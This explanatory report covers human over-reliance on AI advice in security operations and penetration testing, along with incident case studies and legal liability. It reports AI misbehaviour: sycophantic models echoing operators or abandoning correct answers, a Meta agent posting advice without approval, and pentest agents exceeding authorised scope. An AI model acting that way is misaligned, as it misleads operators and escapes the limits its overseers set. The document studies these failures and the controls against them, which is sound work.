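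The sources in this experiment were real and mostly relevant. If a model supplies links that don't support its answer, an operator who never opens them may trust the answer more for no good reason. Several people told the researchers that links made an answer seem credible simply by being there.

People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70% of the time) than when it was consistent (83%). Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. In a long troubleshooting session, such software could flag a diagnosis that conflicts with output the operator pasted in an hour earlier.

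### Models that agree with the operator

In pilot tests for their security experiment, Tariq and colleagues found that overly agreeable models swayed participants' decisions. They then instructed the models to reason independently and justify their conclusions. They didn't compare agreeable and independent versions in the main experiment, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Some participants made agreement more likely by including their own verdict in the question. One wrote, "I see it as a 'phishing' email", while another asked the model to check whether the email was phishing or legitimate. If the model agrees with the first participant, its answer looks like a second opinion but may only repeat the participant's own. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which models often abandoned correct answers when somebody challenged them, even with invalid arguments. An operator with a theory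 should therefore write it down but leave it out of the question.

### Whether some people resist bad advice better

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, looked for differences between people by giving security tasks to two focus groups of master's students, 11 without a model and 10 who could use one. The students also answered six questions measuring resilience, meaning how well they recover from stress. Resilience scores correlated strongly with accuracy in the group with a model (0.86) and less strongly in the other (0.49).

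Pekaric and colleagues suggest that resilient people use a model more critically, but they didn't measure how much anyone checked its advice. With so few people, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. Resilience scores in the group with a model also varied very little, with a standard deviation of 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30, so the strong correlation depends on differences of a point or two. This is too little evidence to justify choosing or training staff by resilience.

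### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is any step that makes people think before they accept advice. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). According to that description, some people had to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some had to choose whether to see it. These steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the versions that worked best.

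Later tests outside security are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

Ashktorab and colleagues tested answering first in a study of 34 employees who wrote replies to personnel questions. Each person wrote eight replies, and the model's suggested text was wrong for four of them. Wrong suggestions lowered the quality of the replies, and writing an answer first didn't significantly reduce the harm. Only about a third of the participants used this method, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit. People also used the wrong text in only 13% of cases, which left little over-reliance to prevent.

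The replies show why a first answer may not be enough. One person first wrote that they did not have the information, then saw the model's wrong suggestion and based the final reply on it. Others kept their own correct answer and added the model's wrong one, so the customer would have received both. A security report could go wrong in the same way if a tester adds a model's account of a weakness without removing the parts that conflict with the evidence.

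Answering first also takes effort. One participant said it was easier to edit a suggestion than to start from scratch, and Ashktorab and colleagues recommend adding the step only when the model isn't highly confident. That would save work, but analysts would then skip the step when the model is confident and wrong. A SOC would probably be safer basing the choice on how much harm a mistake could do, for example by asking analysts to answer first when they are deciding whether to close an alert about an important server.

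### Saying what would prove the diagnosis wrong

Operators can also examine the reasoning behind a suggestion. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed a model's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Another had to work out how the result would change if a step were different. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

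People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and people who imagined a different step accepted the most. The difference was significant but modest (0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1). Neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise, so the experiment doesn't show that either exercise is better than none. People found imagining a different step more helpful even though that group missed the most errors, so user satisfaction was a poor guide to what worked, as it was in the 2021 experiment.

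A more direct exercise for hands-on work is to write down the diagnosis and a result that would count against it before running anything. Suppose an alert shows that a laptop contacted an unfamiliar server at two in the morning, and the model suggests a backup program as the cause. The analyst writes, "If this is right, the laptop's records will show the backup program running at two." If the records show that it wasn't running, the analyst has to drop the explanation.

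The prediction has to be one that could fail. Finding the backup program on the laptop would prove little, because it would be there with or without an intruder. Writing the prediction before seeing the output matters because an analyst who already likes an explanation can make almost any output fit it. The contest team P3 had the model make such predictions, but operators who make their own don't depend on the model for a way to prove it wrong.

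An operator can also decide at the start how many fixes may fail before they abandon a diagnosis. In the earlier file-server example, each fix had a 50% chance of failing even when the diagnosis was right. A limit of two failures would therefore abandon a right diagnosis 25% of the time, a limit of three 12.5%, and a limit of four about 6%. Higher limits waste more time when the diagnosis is wrong. If the operator can return to an abandoned diagnosis later, a limit of three or four would be reasonable here. Setting the limit early helps because the operator hasn't yet spent time that they want to justify.

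Starting afresh should mean opening a new chat with the original problem, the observed facts and a list of the fixes that failed. If the operator pastes in a summary written by the old chat, it will probably include the wrong diagnosis.

### Asking a model to do the checking

Operators could save effort by having a model check the advice. The security experiments in *Trusting the Tool* show how much the usefulness of that check depends on the model's task. In ordinary code audits, one model, deepseek-chat, disputed the analyser's false alarms in 80% of its answers but disputed false reassurances in only 28%.

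The researchers then asked the same model, in a separate request, to compare each note with the code. It refuted 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false alarms. The model could usually detect a false reassurance, but it often didn't check the note when asked only to audit the code.

They next ran this separate check before the audit and listed the refuted notes beside the others. On new code with false reassurances, deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance. Rewording the reassurances as claims to verify had at first raised detection from 64% to 82%, but on other code the gain shrank to seven points and could have been due to chance. An instruction to be sceptical is therefore a weak safeguard, even if it seems to work on the first few examples.

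The separate check, deepseek-chat, also rejected 45% of the analyser's true warnings, so an analyst who used it to filter out false alarms could miss many real ones.

Asking the same model for a second opinion is less useful than it seems, because both answers can have the same fault. Suppose a model makes ten errors and a reviewer normally catches 80% of errors. If the reviewer is equally likely to miss any error, whatever its cause, two get through. But if five of the ten come from a fact missing from the operator's description, and the reviewer works from the same description and misses all five, it catches only four of the ten and six get through.

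Opening a new chat removes the earlier diagnosis, but the model has the same training, and the operator may give it the same incomplete description. Another company's model may share the weakness. *Trusting the Tool* tested seven further models from several companies, and false reassurances significantly lowered detection in four of them.

The separate check helped, even though the same model did it, because the model had to look at the code again. Similarly, when participant A04 in the penetration-testing experiment by Yu and colleagues asked the agent to review its report, the agent found inconsistencies and reran the test. Operators who ask a model to check something should ask for the line of code, log entry or test result that settles the question, and then read it themselves.

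### When approval becomes routine

Many agents ask permission before they act, which gives the operator a chance to check, but people may soon start approving requests without reading them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to stop the requests.

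These are small groups outside security, but larger collections of incidents fit the same pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had switched to automatic approval, which can spare them hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't include enough information for them to decide. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

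Security testers in the experiment by Yu and colleagues also seldom held an agent back when responding to its requests. They restricted or stopped its work in 6.7% of these cases, compared with 39.1% of cases where they stepped in on their own initiative. Part of this difference is to be expected, since people often interrupt an agent because they have seen something wrong, while many of its requests may be harmless. But the difference suggests that waiting for the agent to ask is a poor way to supervise it.

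One option is for the agent to ask for permission less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that permission requests from Claude Code fell by 84% when the agent could act freely inside a sandbox. A session with 200 requests would then have 32, and reading them all at ten seconds each would take about five minutes instead of 33. This is safe only if somebody has set up the sandbox correctly, because the operator no longer sees what happens inside it.

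Another approach is to make careless approval less dangerous. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" covers only a limited area, such as one project folder. People granted these limited permissions about 3.5 times as often as they granted lasting permission under the ordinary system. They may not have read the requests any more carefully, but each approval gave the system less access.

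Some agents make fewer requests by asking for approval of a whole plan, but people can overlook errors in plans too, as the writing experiment by Ghosh and colleagues showed. Tools can also have a model review each action, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test with deliberately ambiguous instructions in which such systems missed some actions that exceeded the agent's permission.

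Routine approval is sensible for commands that the operator can easily undo, but dangerous when a request to delete a client's data looks just like the fifty harmless requests before it. Tools could require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, and show what each action would change as well as the command.

### Limits that do not depend on attention

A written scope lists the systems an agent may test, but it doesn't prevent the agent from testing others. Participant A15 explicitly restricted the agent to authorised networks, and it still went outside them. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend using software to check each action against a list of authorised targets, and routing all traffic through a gateway that blocks connections to any other target. They didn't test these controls, but a working gateway would have made A03's mistaken approval harmless, because choosing an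 option from the agent's menu wouldn't have changed the gateway's list.

A block that covers only the tester's own machine applies to connections to an authorised server, but not to what the agent does from that server after breaking in, so the client may also need to block traffic between its internal networks. The agent must not be able to change the list, and somebody has to check it, since one mistyped address could authorise tests on another company's system.

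Network limits also don't protect the systems inside the scope. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked. A disposable sandbox can contain such mistakes, but it should hold no real passwords and have no connection to live systems. Otherwise, a mistake may cause damage that restoring the sandbox can't undo.

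Backups limit the damage when work has to happen on a real system. With hourly backups, a bad command destroys at most about an hour's data, provided the agent can't delete the copies and someone has checked that they can be restored. But a backup can't undo the disclosure of a client's password or reveal an intruder whose alert an analyst has closed.

Reporting software can enforce the link between claims and evidence that Yu and colleagues recommend. It could reject any finding that lacks the target's address, the time, the action taken or the raw output. It could also compare that address with the one in the log, so that catching an error like A01's wouldn't depend on someone noticing it.

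A02's overstated account takeover would be harder to catch automatically, because the finding could have linked to a genuine test that didn't prove the claim. Somebody would still have to read the output, but that could take a minute instead of a search through thousands of files. A SOC could do the same for alerts by attaching to each closure the search behind it and the number of records that search returned. The software could then send any closure based on an empty search back to an analyst.

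## Cases in which unchecked advice or output was acted on

People also act on wrong advice in live systems, where researchers haven't planted the errors and customers or colleagues may be harmed. In early 2026, engineers at Meta and Amazon followed wrong advice from AI tools, which exposed internal data at Meta and caused problems on Amazon's retail website. These engineers weren't testing security, but like an operator looking at a suggested command, they had to decide whether to check the advice before acting on it. At curl, an open-source software project, people submitted AI-written vulnerability reports without checking them, so the maintainers had to.

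### An answer on Meta's internal forum

In March 2026, The Information reported that an AI agent had set off a major security alert at Meta. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the employee who had asked the question then followed the agent's recommendation, which led to some engineers gaining access to systems they had no permission to see.

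The exposure lasted about two hours and included sensitive company and user data. Meta confirmed the incident but told The Information that "no user data was mishandled". Engadget also cites a source who knew of no evidence that anyone had used the access. Meta had an interest in playing the incident down, but its statement could well be true, since staff can have access to data without opening it.

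The agent posted its answer without approval, so the engineer had no chance to check it before anyone else saw it. The employee could still have tested the recommended action or asked a colleague who knew the system. Engadget doesn't describe the advice or any check the employee made, so it is hard to tell whether this was over-reliance in the strict sense.

The data became accessible only after a person followed advice that the agent had posted on a forum without approval. The Information calls the agent "rogue" and blames the exposure on that unapproved post. Meta's internal report also mentioned other contributing issues, which it did not specify, according to Engadget. Having a second person review the change might have prevented the exposure, but barring the agent from changing any system would not have, because a person made the change.

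### Outdated advice at Amazon

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four severe incidents hit Amazon's retail website in a single week that March. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineer in that case had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The statement doesn't identify the incident, so it is unclear whether the advice contributed to the six-hour outage.

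Looking the advice up in the company's documentation might not have helped, because an engineer could have found the same outdated page the advice came from and taken it as confirmation. Checking when the page was last updated, or comparing it with how the live system was set up, would have been safer.

Amazon also called the cause "unrelated to AI" in its statement, because its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. The engineer made that error after following an AI tool's advice, so it is odd to call the cause unrelated. Weak safeguards may well explain why the damage spread, though, and fixing them would protect the site from every kind of mistake.

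Outsiders can't easily tell how large a part AI played in the other incidents. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and the second didn't. Somebody may have removed the reference because it was wrong, or because it was true and embarrassing. Amazon disputes the newspaper's reporting and points out that the newspaper corrected some of it.

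The two sides also disagree about what changed afterwards. According to internal documents that CNBC obtained, a senior vice president wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, but says it has updated its internal guidance.

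Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* describes two earlier outages at Amazon's cloud business in which AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator. In both, the engineers finalised changes without a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required. Amazon called AI's involvement a "coincidence" and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. That may be right, but a second approval can catch a bad change from any source.

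### Unchecked reports to curl

curl is a widely used command-line tool for transferring data. Its maintainers used to run a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting vulnerabilities. In January 2026, ITPro reports, they received seven submissions within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, and the lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that dealing with them "took a good while".

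Someone who submits a model's vulnerability report unchecked has acted on its output, but if the report is wrong, the maintainers lose most of the time. As an invented example, suppose one unchecked report in 100 earns a $1,000 reward. Each report is worth $10 on average to its sender, who may need only a few minutes to produce it. If the maintainers spend an hour on each, they work 100 hours to find one vulnerability. The sender therefore has little reason to check, even though checking would save the maintainers far more time than it took.

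Stenberg first tried to change the senders' behaviour. According to LWN, curl added a form requiring people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. Banning senders didn't work well because they could open a new account the next day, and public shaming reduced the problem without ending it. The declaration was also a poor test of quality, since people could lie and a careful person can use AI to find a real flaw. The maintainers ended the bounty at the end of January.

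In March the maintainers returned to HackerOne, the service they had previously used to receive reports. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), from Stenberg's blog, describes worthless AI reports as no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the maintainers were confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024.

When someone asked what the project had done differently, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Better tools are a likely explanation, because they would increase both the number of reports and their quality. But curl had also stopped paying for reports, which probably deterred some people who sent them hoping for easy money.

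Better reports didn't reduce the work, because at that rate about five in six still don't describe a vulnerability, and a plausible report probably takes longer to reject than an obviously false one. According to Pinggy (2026), a software company's blog, curl accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026. Pinggy blames worthless AI reports for the break, but by Stenberg's account these had largely stopped months earlier, so the number of reports seems a better explanation. The break may also have left curl's users exposed to serious flaws for longer, since anyone who found one during those five weeks had to wait to report it.

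### When the maintainers checked

The maintainers have also checked the results of two AI scans of curl's code and published their findings. heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* covers a scan with Mythos, a model from Anthropic, and *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) covers a larger scan.

| Scan | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Not bugs, or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
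| Mythos | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS-Scanner | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The curl security team spent a few hours on the five Mythos findings and confirmed one low-severity vulnerability. Three other findings were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, so checking it could have ruled them out.

Of the 45 OSS-Scanner findings, 41 pointed to a real fault, although most of those faults were not security problems. One finding wrongly reported correct code in curl as vulnerable and recommended replacing it with a version that would have introduced that vulnerability. The maintainers rejected the advice after comparing it with their code.

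Here an independent check caught bad advice from a scanner with a good record. A maintainer who had already confirmed dozens of real faults could easily have applied the next fix without much thought. Only about 2% of the findings were harmful in this way, but a new vulnerability in widely used software could affect many people, so by the decision rule even a fairly long check was worthwhile. The maintainers also knew the code well, and someone less familiar with it might have found the same explanation convincing.

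Rejecting AI-written reports on sight would also have been a mistake. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced that the October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, and that the project had moved it forward by a few weeks after a report of one significant flaw. Maintainers who stop reading reports risk missing the next significant flaw, whether or not a model helped to find this one.

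### The patches of November 2026

In November 2026, a series of outages hit US banks, Microsoft's email service, air travel and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). The reporting links them to a rush to install fixes after AI tools found large numbers of flaws. It does not show that organisations installed AI-written fixes without testing them properly, which would put the outages with the cases above.

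The evidence for even that link varies by outage. It is strongest for the NSA outage, because Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, publicly connected it to patching (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*). Clayton also described the week's outages as separate events.

*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a newspaper report that banks blamed outages on rushed fixes. The report relied on three unnamed people who knew about private talks with members of Congress. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team gave the same explanation to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*. The case is weakest for air travel, where the head of the Federal Aviation Administration blamed contractor errors and network glitches (The Irish Times, *Contractor errors and network glitches led to US air travel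 outage*, 2026).

Forlini also quotes Amit Shah, who runs an AI company: "The person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." Approval could plausibly fail this way, and the problem resembles the permission requests that give an agent's user too little information. But Shah was commenting as an outsider, and Forlini notes it is unclear what information the AI tools gave the people who approved the fixes.

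Skipping some tests may have been reasonable, because the cost of a check (c) in the decision rule includes the risk that attackers use the flaw while staff are still testing the fix. The security firm VulnCheck knew of real attacks on 1,363 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, according to the Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). There was probably time, then, to test the fixes for most flaws. But staff can't be sure which flaws attackers will use next, and emergency fixes to core systems are the most likely to break something else.

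Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, reports a study in which AI-written fixes often left part of the vulnerability open. That is a good reason to test such fixes, but it is not evidence that they caused these outages.

### Why cases can't give a rate

Amazon's own statement shows that an outdated page can affect a live website when an engineer follows an AI tool's advice based on that page. This one case, though well documented, can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because nobody outside the company knows how many times engineers followed such advice that week without trouble. Researchers can count errors when they record every session, including the uneventful ones, as Yu and colleagues did with their testers.

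Counting published incidents doesn't solve this, because each of these cases became public for an unusual reason. The Information obtained Meta's internal documents, Amazon wanted to correct a newspaper, and Stenberg writes openly about a project whose code anyone can read. A bank or small security firm that made a similar mistake might never have to explain it in public.

Several articles about a case may also share one source. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* covers the Meta incident and lists a single report, from The Verge. Both that report and Engadget's credit The Information. Meta's confirmation leaves little doubt that the incident happened, but the extra articles don't independently confirm the details.

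The missing cases probably also differ from the published ones, because an outage is hard to hide, while a wrong all-clear in a security operations centre may leave no sign. Public cases could therefore make it look as if bad advice mainly breaks systems, even if missed attacks do more damage.

Errors that people catch appear even less often in the public record. An operator who spots a bad command usually types a different one, and since nothing breaks, there is no incident to investigate. Even the contest chats contained few open rejections. Companies also have little to gain from announcing that a tool they bought or built nearly caused an outage.

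We can't tell how well people check a model's suggestions without knowing how many errors they caught. Suppose operators at one company receive 1,000 wrong suggestions and catch 990, while operators at another receive 20 and catch ten. The companies look equally careless from outside because each ends up with ten mistakes, but the first caught 99% of the errors and the second caught half. The curl scans are more informative than most case reports because the maintainers published how they judged every finding, including the ones they rejected. A security team could keep a similar tally by recording what it decided about each of a model's suggestions for one week each month.

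## Who answers when unchecked advice causes harm

When unchecked advice causes an outage, somebody has to bear the loss, and the person who ran the command may face discipline or prosecution. Security work carries an extra legal risk, because a command that a client has paid someone to run on one server can be a crime if it is run on the server next to it.

Suppose a British security firm is testing a retailer's online shop under a contract that lists twelve addresses. A tester pastes scan results into a chat model, which suggests testing a nearby server and supplies a command. The server isn't on the list and belongs to a delivery company that shares a network with the retailer. The tester runs the command without checking the list, the server crashes, and the delivery company loses £60,000 of business in six hours.

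A chief information security officer interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* asked, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?" The officer named the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief and the vendor as candidates, and added that a customer hit by ransomware would want accountability and wouldn't care about the technology. Practitioners in the study also disagreed about whether any law applied. One in the EU was convinced there were no regulations, while another thought the rules were "showstoppers".

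### The tester: permission and intent

Under the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, unauthorised access is a crime only if the person knows at the time that it is unauthorised. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, a guide for prosecutors in England and Wales, confirms that recklessness about permission isn't enough. The US equivalent, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has three offences of causing damage (text from govinfo, the US government's document service, 2014).

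| Offence | Permission | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| UK, section 1 | The person knows the access is unauthorised | None needed |
| UK, section 3 | The person knows the act is unauthorised | The person intends to impair a computer, or is reckless about it |
| UK, section 3ZA | The person knows the act is unauthorised | Serious damage, or a significant risk of it, for instance to health services, caused intentionally or recklessly |
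| US, (a)(5)(A) | The damage is unauthorised | The person knowingly sends a command and intends the damage |
| US, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation | Reckless |
| US, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | Any damage and loss, even by accident |

The tester in the example never looked at the list and so didn't know that the server was off limits. That is careless, but it probably isn't a crime in the UK. A tester who saw that the address was missing from the list and went ahead anyway could be guilty of unauthorised access, which has a maximum sentence of two years. If the tester also realised that the command might crash the server, the maximum under section 3 is ten years.

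The model's suggestion does not give the tester permission, which has to come from somebody entitled to control the computer, in this case the delivery company. The suggestion could still matter as evidence of what the tester believed, especially if the model had wrongly described the server as part of the shop.

This rule seems to favor testers who don't check. Courts can treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, which reduces that advantage, but this doesn't cover a tester who simply forgot to check. That kind of carelessness has to be addressed through civil claims and professional discipline.

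Using an agent wouldn't obviously protect the tester either. In an older case that the Crown Prosecution Service discusses, two police officers asked a computer operator to look up records for their private use, and the court held that they had not committed the section 1 offence. The House of Lords later suggested that this was because the operator, who didn't know their purpose, had not exceeded his own authority. A tester who uses an agent is not acting through an innocent colleague, and under section 3 causing an act counts as doing it.

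Prosecutors must also consider the public interest. The £60,000 loss would count in favour of a prosecution, and the absence of concealment against it. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a researcher worried about having accessed a criminal's network. A senior police officer told the researcher not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups replied that nobody can get insurance or instruct colleagues on that basis.

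The British government plans to add a legal defence for researchers, but the version The Record described in May 2026 wouldn't help this tester. It covered only scanning, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a weakness. They would also have to hold an accreditation that only about 300 people had, and do the tests personally. The plans didn't address whether a test run by an agent counts as personal. The government said it was still refining them.

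In the US, the third offence looks harsher because an accidental crash is enough. How harsh it is depends largely on whether "intentionally" covers only the access or also the lack of permission. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been to charge unauthorised access only when the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorised. In practice this brings US prosecutions closer to the British rule, but the policy doesn't bind a company that sues.

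### The employer: care, skill and supervision

The delivery company would more likely sue the security firm than the tester, because employers are generally liable for careless mistakes employees make in the course of their work. The retailer could also bring a claim, since under English law a contract for services includes an implied promise of reasonable care and skill. A court would ask what a competent tester would have done. Few would defend running an unfamiliar command against an address without checking that the address was on the list, regardless of where the command came from.

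But the delivery company has no contract with the firm, and English courts rarely compensate a stranger for purely financial loss caused by negligence. In *Spartan Steel* (1972), contractors cut a factory's power cable. The Court of Appeal let the factory recover the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on metal it couldn't melt during the power cut. By the same reasoning, the delivery company might recover the cost of a damaged machine but still bear most of the £60,000 itself, although it had no part in any of the decisions.

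The same outage could lead to a stronger claim in the US. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims as well as prosecutions. A civil claim typically requires a loss of at least $5,000, and revenue lost while a service is interrupted counts towards that amount.

Professional bodies increasingly expect firms to control how their staff use AI. CREST, an international body that accredits security companies, updated its nine principles for AI in May 2026. Under these principles, competent staff review a model's output, challenge its decisions and intervene where needed, and the firm uses both technical and procedural controls to keep AI within its authorised purpose. A firm that only told its testers to be careful would fall short because it would have no technical controls.

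In July 2026, Simpson (2026) announced that CREST would accredit companies for responsible use of AI, with separate requirements for penetration testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, the scheme is optional but comes under CREST's existing complaints and disciplinary processes. A client of an accredited firm could therefore complain to CREST without going to court, though disciplining the firm wouldn't repay the delivery company.

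Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists ten firms in the first accredited group. Simpson cites CREST research in which 69% of penetration-testing providers already used AI, so most of them presumably work without the accreditation. A court could treat CREST's requirements as a guide to good practice, but they are optional and few firms have met them, so they are weak evidence of what every competent firm does. There is even less guidance for SOCs, because CREST lists its requirements for AI in security operations as still to come.

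### The client: what the written rules allowed

Before a penetration test, the client and the testing firm agree on written rules of engagement. These normally set out the scope, dates, permitted methods, and emergency contacts. They also give the tester permission to do things that would otherwise be illegal, so their wording can determine whether a mistake is a breach of contract or a possible crime.

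If the retailer had listed the delivery company's address by mistake, the tester would have had good reason to believe the test was allowed. The retailer would then carry much of the responsibility, because it had offered permission it had no right to give. Shared networks and rented servers make this an easy mistake. In the example the list was correct, so the retailer did most of what anyone could expect of it, although it could have warned the firm about the shared network.

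The House of Lords has held that when employees are accused of exceeding their access, the employer must have clearly defined the limits of their authority. A contract that described the scope only as "the retailer's network" would leave a tester similarly unsure what was allowed. The rules for a test can also name the one person who may extend the scope and require that permission in writing. An option chosen from an agent's menu, like the one that participant A03's agent treated as authorisation, would then clearly not extend the scope.

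Clients may also want a say in whether the tester uses a model. CREST's principles require firms to tell clients about AI use that may affect the service or the client's risk, and to explain what could happen to the client's data. If a retailer knew that an AI agent would choose targets, it could insist on a network block before the test began.

### The developer: terms of use and European law

Developers' terms generally make users responsible for checking a model's output. OpenAI's terms for individual users, effective December 2024, required them to evaluate output before using it, with human review where appropriate. OpenAI also limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, which is $240 for someone paying $20 a month.

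Courts can refuse to enforce unreasonable limits, and these terms don't bind the delivery company, which never agreed to them. But the company would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, and in England it would face the same obstacle over financial loss. Its argument would be stronger if the tester had given the model the address list and the model had suggested an unlisted server anyway. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't allow civil claims under the Act for negligently designed software.

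The developer seems unlikely to face criminal liability. Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers anyone who supplies a program believing that it is likely to be used for computer misuse. To judge what is likely, prosecutors consider whether the program is widely used for legitimate purposes and sold through legitimate channels. A general chat model would easily meet both criteria.

If the same outage happened in France, two EU laws might seem to help. Under the AI Act, developers of "high-risk" systems must design them for human oversight and take account of automation bias, which the Act names. Organisations that use such systems must keep the systems' logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the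 latest for most of the listed uses. Anyone affected would need to check which date is in force.

The date probably doesn't matter for this tester. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but its introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A general chat model that helps with a penetration test is unlikely to count as high-risk on other grounds. The oversight duties usefully describe good practice here, but they probably don't provide a basis for a claim.

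The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. However, only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally. The delivery company couldn't claim for its lost business. Somebody whose family photographs disappeared in the crash might have a claim if a defect in the model caused the loss.

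### Lawyers who filed invented citations

No well-known court ruling deals with a security tester who followed a model's advice. The nearest developed case law concerns lawyers who cited fake cases generated by a chat model. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York federal court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the reply that it was.

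In June 2025, the High Court in London gave a single judgment on *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, two cases in which lawyers had cited rulings that didn't exist. The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 rulings cited were fake. The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and they referred the lawyers involved to their regulators. They warned that in future they would ask whether the people running law firms and barristers' chambers had taken practical steps to prevent unchecked use of AI.

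A month later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. Only one had used ChatGPT, but the other two let filings go out under their names without checking the citations. The judge didn't sanction their firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and had rules on its use.

These rulings carry over to the tester in some ways. Asking the model to confirm its own answer didn't count as a check, and relying on somebody else's research was no excuse. An employer's position can depend on what it did beforehand, but a security firm that knows its staff ignore its policy has less reason to be reassured by *Johnson v. Dunn*. One security chief interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reported that employees forwarded data to their private email accounts to put it into ChatGPT.

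The comparison with lawyers is weaker where checking is harder. A lawyer can look up a citation in a legal database in minutes and get a definite answer. A tester often can't tell in advance whether a command will crash a server, because that depends on software and settings that only the owner can see. A claimed break-in may take hours to reproduce, and a failed attempt doesn't prove the claim false.

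Checking whether an address is in the contract, however, is much like checking a citation, because there is one authoritative list and looking at it takes seconds. The rulings therefore suggest that the tester should answer for attacking the wrong server, but they give less guidance about a tester who crashes a server on the list.

An opposing lawyer or a judge can also catch a false citation before it affects the result, whereas a command that crashes a server does so immediately. Courts discipline lawyers partly because lawyers owe duties to the court. Testers owe no similar duty, and few belong to a professional body that can bar them from practice.

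### Whether the last chance settles it

The simplest argument for blaming the tester is that they had the last chance to prevent the crash. The model could only make a suggestion, the employer and the client were elsewhere, and the crash wouldn't have happened if the tester hadn't pressed Enter.

Courts once used a rule of this kind. In *Davies v Mann*, an English case from 1842, a man left his donkey tied up in the road and a wagon ran it over. He could recover the donkey's value despite his own carelessness, because the driver could still have avoided the animal. Britain and most US states later began dividing the loss by each side's fault, largely because all-or-nothing rules were harsh when several people had made mistakes.

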